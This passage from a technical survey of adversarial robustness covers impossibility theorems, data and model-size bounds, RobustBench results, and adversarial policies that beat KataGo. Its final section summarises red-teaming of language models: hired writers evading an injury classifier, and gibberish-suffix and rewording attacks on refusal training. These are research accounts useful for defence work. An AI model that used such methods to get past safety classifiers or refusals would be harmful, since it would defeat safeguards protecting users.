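Better training can remove the vulnerability only if a robust model exists. For the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, no model is both robust and highly accurate. In 2018 several groups tried to prove something similar for a much wider range of data, using little more than the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

### An argument from geometry

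An image made of $d$ numbers is a point in a space with $d$ dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, one for each label, and an attack succeeds when it moves a point into the wrong region. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, asked how many points can lie far from every boundary. In their simplest case, all inputs lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and the attacker may move each one a distance $\varepsilon$ along the surface. The theorem deals with one class at a time and has three premises:

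- The space has many dimensions.
- The class is spread out. Its peak density is at most $V$ times the density of data that cover the whole sphere evenly, and $V$ is not too large.
- The classifier labels every point on the sphere, and gives this class's label to no more than half of it.

Now draw a point from the class at random. The chance that the classifier gets it wrong, or that the attacker can push it across a boundary, is at least

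$$1 - V\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{d-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\Big)$$

With 1,000 dimensions, an allowed move of 0.1 and $V=1$, the exponential is about 0.0068 and the bound is $1 - 0.627 \times 0.0068$, or 99.6%. The move is short, since two random points on this sphere are almost always about 1.57 apart. A class with $V=1$ covers the whole sphere and overlaps with every other class. If two classes each fill their own half of the sphere, $V$ is 2 and the bound is 99.2%.

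A globe of radius 1 helps to explain the result. A band reaching 0.1 north of the equator holds about 10% of the northern hemisphere. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the same band holds more than 99% of it. The squares of a point's 1,000 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.03 from zero, and 0.1 is about three times that. Nearly every point is therefore close to a boundary along the equator, whichever direction one calls north. Any other boundary that divides the sphere into equal halves has at least as many points within a given distance of it, by a classical result called the isoperimetric inequality.

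A classifier can protect one class by giving that class's label to nearly every input. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, give the example of data with 95% dogs and 5% cats. A classifier that labels every input "dog" has a robust accuracy of 95% but gets every cat wrong. Two labels can't both cover more than half of the sphere, so at most one class can be protected this way.

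Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so real pictures lie in a cube, and Shafahi's group proved a similar bound for that shape. If a class fills the cube evenly and the attacker may move a picture by a straight-line distance of 1, the bound is 99.97%. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so an attacker can move it that far by changing each value by less than 5/255. But under the more usual limit of 8/255 on each value, the bound guarantees nothing, even for evenly spread data. A better proof would not help much, because even a very simple classifier can resist most attacks under this limit. If a classifier only checks whether one particular value exceeds 0.5, an attacker can reverse its answer on only about 6% of evenly spread pictures.

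### Data that fill little of the space

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. In the sphere example, $V$ multiplies 0.0042, so the bound drops to zero when $V$ reaches about 236. A class that evenly covers 1/236 of the sphere has that density. A class can reach this density without extreme crowding, because in 1,000 dimensions a cap that starts just 0.08 north of the equator covers only about 1/236 of the sphere.

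Pictures fill the cube evenly only if every pixel is independent of its neighbours, like the static on an old television. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the data are far more concentrated. Shafahi and colleagues imagined enlarging the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. Two-by-two blocks turn an image of 28 by 28 into one of 56 by 56, which quadruples the number of dimensions. They proved that the distance an attacker needs to fool every possible classifier then doubles. The length of the image, measured in the same way, also doubles, so the extra dimensions make no difference to the underlying task.

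Ordinary networks were nevertheless easier to fool on the enlarged digits, and this must be due to a weakness in their training. The vulnerability of adversarially trained networks followed the predicted doubling. CIFAR-10 photographs have almost as many dimensions as the digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, but networks trained on the photographs were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the photographs being less concentrated than the digits.

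Pal and colleagues reversed the geometric argument by proving that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated. The safe points of a class are those that lie more than $\varepsilon$ inside the region with that class's label, and in high dimensions they fill only a tiny fraction of that region. For example, shrinking the radius of a 1,000-dimensional ball by a tenth leaves only about $2\times10^{-46}$ of its volume. Nearly all members of a robustly classified class must therefore lie in a tiny part of the space.

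Concentration alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes can be concentrated in the same small region. A second theorem by Pal's group also requires the classes to be separated. If nearly all of each class lies in a region of its own, and few members of any class come within $2\varepsilon$ of another class's region, then a robust classifier exists. It assigns each class's label to every point within $\varepsilon$ of that class's region.

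Their example uses the same sphere as Shafahi's theorem. Every member of one class lies within 0.1 of a point $P$, and the density rises without limit towards $P$. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. Shafahi's bound gives no information about the first class, because $V$ is infinite, and it doesn't apply to the second if the classifier assigns that class's label to more than half of the sphere. In 1,000 dimensions, a classifier with its boundary at a distance of 0.2 from $P$ is almost perfectly accurate and almost perfectly robust to moves of 0.1. Such a move cannot carry any member of the first class across the boundary, and it could do so only for members of the second class within 0.3 of $P$, which make up less than $10^{-500}$ of that class.

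The two sets of theorems are compatible because they describe different data, but nobody knows the density of real photographs. Shafahi's group point out that adding random noise can always thicken a thin sheet of data. The density is then finite and the theorem applies to the noisy pictures, although the density may still be too high for the bound to be informative. The group call the question in their title "ill-posed", because the limits depend on the dataset, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

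The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured within image collections are some evidence that the separation condition holds, but they don't settle the question. The first theorem by Pal's group doesn't settle it either, because it assumes that a robust classifier exists. Pal's group and others cite human vision as evidence for that assumption.

### Human vision as evidence

The faint patterns that make neural networks misclassify photographs seldom mislead people. If people are robust, at least one robust classifier exists, and a theorem that rules out robustness for every classifier must have a premise that real images don't meet. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues raise this objection in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) to a theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi that would also apply to human vision. The theorem treats each image as the output of a smooth function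 of many random numbers. Bubeck and colleagues infer from human robustness that, for real images, this function may have to change so quickly that the theorem's bound is weak.

Human vision also seems to conflict with theorems that infer vulnerability to small changes from a classifier's ordinary mistakes. In spaces where nearly every point is close to any region of reasonable size, even a small region of errors means that a small change can cause most inputs to be misclassified. Pal and colleagues reply that people sometimes mistake a badly written 5 for a 6, yet seem very robust to small changes in the image.

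Experiments have since weakened the claim that people are robust. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used models adapted to match the first stages of human vision to make adversarial images that transfer well between networks. The alterations influenced the answers of people who had little time to look. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that alterations influenced people. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports a much stronger effect. Small alterations found using robustly trained networks, unlike those from ordinary networks, could strongly and precisely change which category people saw, with a disruption of about 90% in one test.

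Nobody can compute the gradients of a brain, so all these attacks rely on surrogate models. Measured human robustness is therefore an upper limit, like any robust accuracy from an incomplete search, and better surrogates have already lowered it. The standard of correctness is also a problem, because the right label for most photographs is whatever people see. If a small alteration makes nearly everyone see a dog, it is hard to call "dog" wrong, so a typical human observer is robust by definition.

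Still, alterations that make an ordinary network fail on almost every picture have at most a modest effect on people. This is good evidence that a classifier of everyday images can exist that is much more robust than an ordinary network. It isn't evidence that a classifier can withstand every small change, and it has no bearing on tasks that people can't do by eye, such as spotting a malicious PDF file.

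### How much data robustness takes

Even if a robust model exists, a training procedure has to find it from a limited number of examples. Schmidt's group studied how many more examples robust learning requires than ordinary learning. Their main setting has two classes whose members are scattered around opposite points.

Suppose each input consists of 10,000 measurements. In one class, each measurement averages either $+1$ or $-1$ according to a fixed pattern, and in the other class the signs are reversed. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 hides the pattern, so the sign of a single measurement indicates the right class only 58% of the time. But a learner can do well after seeing one labelled example. The learner uses that example's measurements as weights, multiplies each new measurement by its weight and adds the results. Over 10,000 measurements, most of the noise cancels, and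 the sign of the sum indicates the right class more than 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every measurement by up to 0.5, a tenth of the noise. The attacker pushes each one in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, and the classifier gets almost every input wrong. The weights come from a single noisy example, so most of their size is noise. This noise in the weights causes few errors on ordinary inputs, but the attacker can exploit all of it. If the learner instead uses the average of ten examples, the weights are less noisy, and the classifier gets more than 99% of inputs right under the same attack.

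Schmidt and colleagues proved that cleverer methods can't avoid this cost. In their setting, one example is enough for ordinary learning. For robustness against changes of size $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed is, apart from constant factors, between

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

The lower limit holds for every kind of model and any amount of computation. Its proof uses only one alteration per class, computed from the training examples, that works against any model learned from them. Adversarial examples therefore transfer between models even in this simple setting.

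Robustness requires no extra examples in the group's second setting, where every value is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ before the attack. A classifier can remove any change smaller than 1 by rounding each value to the nearer of the two, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so Schmidt's group added a similar step to networks that read them. The networks then needed far fewer examples to become robust. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the step made no significant difference.

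Their other experiments suggest that photographs behave more like the first setting. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network resisted attacks on almost all its training pictures but on only 47% of new ones. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did.

A factor of $\sqrt{d}$ is large but not prohibitive. Bubeck and colleagues proved that if robust classifiers exist for a family of tasks, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. They concluded that a lack of data is probably not the main obstacle. Their method picks the candidate with the fewest errors under attack, but finding that candidate may take exponentially long.

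Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, settled a more general version of the question. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In this framework, the learner must do well with high probability whatever distribution the data come from. The number of examples this takes depends on the VC dimension of the set of candidate classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the candidates can label in every possible combination. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor. If some candidate makes no robust errors, a number of order

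$$\frac{v + \log(1/\beta)}{\alpha}$$

is enough, where $v$ is the VC dimension, $\alpha$ the robust error that the user will accept and $\beta$ the accepted chance that learning fails. Independent work reached this part of the result slightly earlier. In 2019, the best general bounds could be exponentially larger.

The method has three steps:

1. Form subsets of the training data by keeping or dropping each example with equal probability.
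2. For each subset, find the candidate with the fewest robust errors on it.
3. Classify new inputs by a majority vote of these candidates.

To see why the vote works, suppose it is wrong about an altered version of an example that none of the voters has seen. At least half of the voters are then wrong about it. A voter trained on this example would have been right about every altered version, because some candidate handles all the training examples robustly. So a voter can be wrong only about examples missing from its subset. If the vote made many such mistakes, the voters' errors would have to form a huge number of different patterns, more than candidates with a small VC dimension can produce.

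This doesn't contradict Schmidt's theorem. The PAC guarantee has to cover the hardest possible data. For linear classifiers with 10,000 measurements, the VC dimension is about 10,000, so the guarantee requires at least that many training examples, with or without an attacker. The data in the worked example are far easier, so the gap between one training example and ten is well below the number the guarantee requires.

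Hanneke and Shaeiri's result also rests on several assumptions. The examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as future inputs, and the learner must know exactly which changes an attacker may make. The VC dimension must be finite. For neural networks it grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a network with many more parameters than examples. The second step assumes perfect adversarial training, and the exact version of the method repeats this training for every possible subset of the data, which could take any amount of computing time because the theorem limits only the number of examples.

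### How large a smooth model must be

A network with too few parameters may have no robust solution within its range, however much data it gets. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied how many parameters a model needs if its output must change slowly as the input moves. They measure this with the Lipschitz constant $L$: moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$. For $n$ training examples with $d$ numbers each, and a model with $p$ parameters, they proved that $L$ is at least of order

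$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely the model fits the labels. In general, about $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples. With only that many, $L$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$, or about 55 for CIFAR-10 pictures. To keep $L$ at a constant level, the model needs about $nd$ parameters. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, that is about 154 million.

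The proof uses the same geometry as the sphere theorem. On spread-out data in many dimensions, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value almost everywhere. If the training examples are randomly labeled $+1$ or $-1$, a particular function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits them all with probability at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent only about $e^p$ essentially different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so one of them is likely to fit all the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

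Bubeck and Sellke's law needs three premises. First, the parameters must not be enormous. Second, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that slowly changing functions stay close to their average on them, or must be a mixture of groups that each satisfy it. Third, the labels must contain some randomness that the inputs can't explain, and the model's error on the training data must be below the level of that randomness. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the second premise. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) loosens the conditions on how the inputs concentrate and extends the law to models with several outputs and to examples that are not independent.

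A developer can avoid the remaining premise, about noisy labels, by stopping training before the model starts to memorise the noise, an option Bubeck and Sellke mention themselves. This is consistent with Nakkiran's experiment, in which overfitting made a robust network fragile.

The law gives only a minimum size, so a model larger than that can still be fragile. Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with real networks, in a discussion they describe as highly speculative. For MNIST, they replaced the number of pixels with a guess at how many independent ways the images vary, and estimated that a robust model needs between $10^6$ and $10^7$ parameters. In experiments by Mądry's group, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around $2\times10^5$ parameters and reached about 95% at around $3\times10^6$. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters,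 while the robustly trained networks of the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. Robust ImageNet models might therefore have been missing simply because nobody had trained a large enough network.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić proved in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) that for certain classification tasks, any network of a fixed size is either inaccurate or unstable once there is enough data. A network is unstable in this sense if an arbitrarily small change to at most two of the input's numbers can make it wrong near some of the training or test points. A network that is both accurate and stable exists for the same data, but its size has to depend on the data. Adversarial training can't help while the size stays fixed, because no network of that size is both accurate and stable.

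The conditions for this result are far from practice, although Bastounis and colleagues present it as a barrier for current deep learning. "Enough data" means more examples than a constant times the product of all the layer widths raised to the power 1.5. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 units each, that is about $10^{45}$ times the constant. The guaranteed stability is also slight, because the protected distance around each point shrinks with the fourth power of the number of examples, so ten times as much data makes it 10,000 times smaller.

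### Robust models that are infeasible to compute

A robust model may exist, and the data may be enough to identify it, but finding it may still take more computation than is feasible. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task of this kind in 2018. They start with a featureless cloud of points in many dimensions and choose a few hidden directions at random. The two classes are far apart along these directions, so a classifier that uses them is very robust. But each class closely matches the cloud in its averages, so a learning algorithm that isn't given the directions can detect almost no difference. The task also has an easy solution, a linear classifier that separates the classes well but fails when the input changes slightly.

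The proof applies to statistical query algorithms, which learn only from statistical averages over the data. They include gradient descent and most other common methods. Bubeck's group showed that such an algorithm needs exponentially many averages in $d$ to find a robust classifier, even if each average is extremely precise. The proof doesn't cover methods that compare individual examples, though the group expected them to fail too. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, ruled out those methods as well for a new task, using a standard cryptographic assumption. In that task, a classifier exists that withstands changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but no efficient algorithm can learn one.

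It is unclear whether this kind of hardness explains why real networks fail. In the hard tasks, somebody deliberately hid the robust pattern, but the shapes that people use to recognise animals are not hidden in that way. Bastounis and colleagues similarly show that, for some standard training problems, nearly optimal networks exist but no randomised algorithm can compute one with probability above one half.

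Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, proved a positive result that does cover computing time. They assume that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. Their benchmark is the most accurate classifier with a small boundary, meaning that for some fixed number $K$ and every distance $r$, at most a share $Kr$ of inputs lies within $r$ of the boundary. A single flat boundary has a $K$ of about 0.8. The algorithm finds a classifier whose error rate exceeds the benchmark's by at most a chosen amount $\alpha$ and whose boundary is of similar size.

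Earlier algorithms could match the rival classifier's accuracy, but the classifiers they produced could have such intricate boundaries that many inputs lay close to one. Fitting a polynomial to the labels while limiting how much it varies around each input would address this, but finding a polynomial's highest and lowest values within a ball is computationally intractable in the worst case. The new algorithm fits a polynomial with an extra coordinate that represents distance from the input. This polynomial gives approximate upper and lower bounds for the surrounding ball if it meets a condition on how quickly it changes, which the algorithm can enforce efficiently.

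For small $r$, the running time is about $d$ raised to the power $K^2/\alpha^2$. With 1,000 dimensions, $K=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, that is $1000^{100}$, or $10^{300}$, steps before constants and logarithmic factors. No computer could run that many steps, although the running time grows only polynomially with $d$ when $K$ and $\alpha$ are fixed. The guarantee covers only moves shorter than $1/K$. Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions have a length of about 32, so the move of 0.1 in the sphere example corresponds to about 3.2 here. The guarantee does not cover a move of that size when $K=1$. Lange and colleagues write that robustness for modern large-scale systems "remains far from reach".

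### How the premises compare with real data

The table compares the main theorems with what researchers know about real data, which mostly means photographs.

| Theorem | Main premise | Does it hold for real data? |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues: nearly every point is misclassified or close to a boundary | The class is spread out over a space with many dimensions | Doubtful for photographs, which are concentrated. Nobody can measure by how much. |
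| Pal and colleagues: a robust classifier exists | Each class lies mostly in its own region, well away from the others | Plausible for images and small changes. Distances within image collections fit it, but nobody has shown it for all images. |
| Schmidt and colleagues: robust learning needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples | Two classes with bell-shaped noise around opposite points | Not literally, but experiments on photographs show a similar gap. |
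| Hanneke and Shaeiri: robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case | Finite VC dimension, known set of changes, perfect adversarial training | Partly. The VC dimension of a large network is finite but too big to be useful, and real adversarial training is imperfect. |
| Bubeck and Sellke: a smooth fit needs about $nd$ parameters | The labels are noisy and the model fits part of the noise | Often, unless training stops early. The number to use for $d$ is uncertain. |
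| Bastounis and colleagues: networks of a fixed size are inaccurate or unstable | Specially constructed tasks, with vastly more data than the network's size | No. Sizes are usually fixed, but deep networks never have that much data. |
| Bubeck and colleagues: a robust classifier exists but is infeasible to learn | The data hide the robust pattern from statistical averages | No evidence that they do. The task is artificial. |
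| Lange and colleagues: an algorithm learns a robust classifier in polynomial time for fixed $K$ and $\alpha$ | Gaussian inputs and an accurate rival with a small boundary | No. Photographs are not Gaussian. |

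## What training for robustness has achieved

The theorems don't settle how robust a classifier of real photographs can be, so the best evidence is what researchers have managed to build. Their results also bear on whether models will become robust as they become more capable. On one view, models fail on adversarial inputs because they are not yet good enough at the task, and the failures will disappear as they improve. Gleave and McLean disagree in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay for the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. They think worst-case performance may keep lagging behind average performance, which would leave even very capable systems open to attack.

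Training can remove attacks or make them harder to find, but only removing them lowers a model's robust risk.

### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records any lower figure that another attack has produced. Its largest table covers CIFAR-10 photographs when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. These entries show the course of progress:

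| Year | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | The same idea with extra, unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million artificial photographs | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million artificial photographs | 93.68% | 73.71% |

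In April 2026 the 2024 network still led the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% for a network of a different design, but that figure comes from their own run of AutoAttack and is not on the leaderboard. Either way, the best networks resist attack on about three quarters of the test photographs. Most of the improvement since 2017 came in the first three years.

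Much of the improvement in robustness came from data. Researchers now train on millions of artificial images made by diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. Wu and colleagues trained the same network design on different mixtures of real and artificial images. With only the real CIFAR-10 training images, robust accuracy against one standard attack was 56.9% and clean accuracy was 77.2%. When 90% of the images were artificial, robust accuracy was 73.8% and clean accuracy was 94.4%. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' finding that robust learning on photographs takes many more examples than ordinary learning.

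For networks whose only defence is adversarial training, the RobustBench figures look reliable. Other attacks have usually lowered them by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody has proved that no attack exists on the three quarters of photographs where AutoAttack found none, but years of searching with full access to the networks have found very few.

Add-on defences have done worse. MeanSparse, an operation that developers insert into a trained network, seemed to raise the 2024 network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that gets around the operation when computing gradients lowered the figure to 73.10%. A second CIFAR-10 network went from 71.07% to 72.08% and then down to 68.94%. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a network that went from 42.67% to 44.78% and then down to 42.25%. All three networks ended with lower robust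 accuracy than they had without the operation.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

If larger networks and more data keep helping, one might hope to reach full robustness by spending more. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far that would go. They trained 233 combinations of network and dataset, with networks of 6 to 316 million parameters, and fitted formulas to the results. With perfectly realistic artificial images, their main formula for the loss under attack is

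$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated from the results. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but $E$ stays the same. When the images are less realistic, $B$ and $E$ are larger, so more data helps less and the final loss is higher.

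According to the formula, the 2023 record network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. The group trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, using the same computation and more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. With more computation, they reached the 73.71% at the top of the leaderboard.

The long-range forecast is much less encouraging. Robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The group's best network had used a little over $10^{21}$, about a billionth of that. A forecast so far beyond the data could easily be wrong about the ceiling. It also covers only one family of network designs, and Wu and colleagues got their higher figure with another. But their results also suggest that gains from scaling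 take a lot of computation, since a larger network and five times as much training raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%.

Bartoldson and colleagues then examined whether the pictures themselves caused the ceiling. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of these photographs, without a time limit, and got about 64% right on average, about 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. If people labelled all the other altered photographs correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

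The group compared these answers with those of GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, and classed 727 of the altered photographs as invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fits the picture. In 39% of these, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the picture into one of a different animal or vehicle. A classifier that labelled such pictures as people do would be marked wrong. Excluding all the invalid photographs, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%.

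Three researchers labelled their own test images, which is weak evidence for a precise figure. The comparison also favours people, because the attack targeted only the network. But the finding that the attack changed what some of these pictures show is hard to dismiss, since earlier experiments had found that alterations computed from robust networks can change what people see. Part of the missing 26% therefore comes from a fault in the benchmark. The larger part is a real weakness in the network, because people recognised most of the pictures that fooled it.

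### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training usually report the clean accuracy of the robust network but not that of an ordinary network of the same design. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated the difference for 186 networks on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the loss was 8.5 points. On CIFAR-100, it was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact design matches.

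The best robust networks lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 93.65%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network. The network that Wu and colleagues trained reached 95.76%. This is higher than the accuracy of the ordinary network in RobustBench's table, but the ordinary network has an older design and was trained on far less data.

Some methods improve both clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, and robust accuracy, measured under attack. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, added a term to adversarial training that pulls a classifier's internal values towards those of a diffusion model given the same picture. For one ImageNet network, clean accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.3% and robust accuracy from 54.3% to 56.4%. There may be a point beyond which improving one on photographs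 requires worsening the other, but present methods have not yet reached it.

### Changes that the training did not cover

A network that resists one kind of change may still fail on another. Huang and colleagues took CIFAR-10 networks trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value and also tested them against an attacker who could move a picture by a straight-line (L2) distance of up to 0.5. This attacker can change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone.

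| Artificial training images | Robust accuracy, changes up to 8/255 (trained against) | Robust accuracy, distance up to 0.5 (not trained against) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| 20 million | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| 50 million, larger network | 70.7% | 69.8% |

At first the two figures rose together, but the last step improved only the kind of robustness that the training targeted. Wu and colleagues reached 86.06% by training directly against the second threat model, about 16 points more than a network whose robustness only carried over from other training. For one of the networks that Huang and colleagues tested on ImageNet, adding artificial images raised robustness to the changes it was trained against from 51.6% to 54.9%, but lowered robustness to straight-line changes from 53.3% to 50.8%.

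Training for robustness also helps only partly with ordinary damage, such as noise in the picture. RobustBench lists an accuracy of 73.46% for an ordinary network on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures. Networks trained against changes of up to 8/255 score between 76% and 83%, and methods aimed at such damage reach up to 92.78%. A developer concerned mainly about dirty lenses would do better with one of those methods.

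Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested a broader range of changes on 36 image models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They laid geometric patterns over photographs, pasted in other objects, added noise, and used pictures of the same things in other styles, such as drawings. They measured the attack success rate, here the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the change. It fell with the number of training images $x$ as

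$$\text{attack success rate (in \%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} x$$

According to this formula, going from 1.2 million training images to 22 billion lowers the attack success rate from about 36% to about 23%. Even that overstates the effect of data, because models trained on more images also tended to be larger, and size mattered more. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a fall of 13.4 percentage points. Attacks on the most robust model, DINOv2-G, succeeded 10.3% of the time, although some other models had trained on about 155 times as many images. DINOv2-G's makers had selected its training images more carefully.

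The group also retrained an older network on pictures with geometric patterns laid over them. The network could then handle patterns of other shapes, but not patterns in new colours. Six people who looked at pictures with one of the hardest patterns got more than 93% right at every level of opacity.

These results partly support the view that robustness comes with capability. The attacks applied the same kinds of change to every model, without searching for the change that would hurt a particular model most. A model can do well on such a test just by being better at recognising things in unusual pictures. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench's table classifies 73% of damaged pictures correctly, but none when an attacker computes the damage.

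### A superhuman program that loses to bad players

Ordinary training does not expose an image classifier to an opponent. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Players capture a group of their opponent's stones by completely surrounding it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by playing against itself, so it trained against an opponent throughout. If greater capability makes any system robust, it should make KataGo robust.

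Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program could make only legal moves, but during training it could query a copy of KataGo's network without limit. It played against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones, and learned only from its own moves.

The first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning that KataGo chose moves directly from its network's output and did not look ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker got KataGo to pass when the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules, then passed too, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change.

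Another attacker, trained against the protected version, exploited a different weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo lets it capture the whole group. This attacker won all 1,048 games against the protected version without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. When the original version examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of games. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

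Most amateur Go players can beat the attacker. Its method is simple enough that human experts learned it and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer. Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind independently trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, another self-taught program. Their attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy examined 800 positions per move.

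KataGo was bound to have some weakness, because perfect play in Go is far beyond any computer and every program must misjudge some positions. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo was far enough from that ideal that its mistakes were easy to find, and a person could exploit them whenever they chose. Extra capability in the form of more search lowered the attacker's win rate, but the attacker still won most games even when KataGo searched an enormous number of positions.

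The weakness was hard to fix even after it was known. KataGo's developers trained the program on positions from the ring attack. Wang and colleagues found that the retrained program could resist the original attacker but lost to an attacker trained further against it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic attempt in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, with three defences:

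- training KataGo on hand-built positions that contain the ring;
- many rounds in which they trained a new attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, and started again;
- replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in the network's design.

Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained to beat the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The program saw thousands of examples of one mistake without learning the general idea behind it, which amateurs learn after losing a few large groups. The researchers concluded that defences need to generalise from fewer examples and that training needs a wider variety of attacks.

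### Adversarial training for language models

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of adversarial training for language models, which aimed for very high reliability on a narrow task. The researchers had a language model continue short pieces of fiction and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which somebody gets hurt. Hired writers then looked for passages that described an injury but got past the classifier, partly with a tool that helped them choose which words to change. The researchers added these passages to the training data and repeated the process.

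The writers took about twice as long to fool the final classifier. The average time per success rose from 20 minutes to 44 without the tool, and from 13 to 26 with it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text. But the writers still succeeded, and half an hour of someone's time is not much of an obstacle. Gleave and McLean cite the experiment as evidence that general systems also remain exploitable after a good deal of adversarial training.

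Later methods replaced much of the human effort with automatic attacks. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to refuse harmful requests followed by strings of gibberish, while a program kept revising the strings to work better against the model. The model became much harder to attack with gibberish, but the gain was smaller for attacks that reword the request in ordinary language. Retraining the image network likewise helped less against patterns in new colours.

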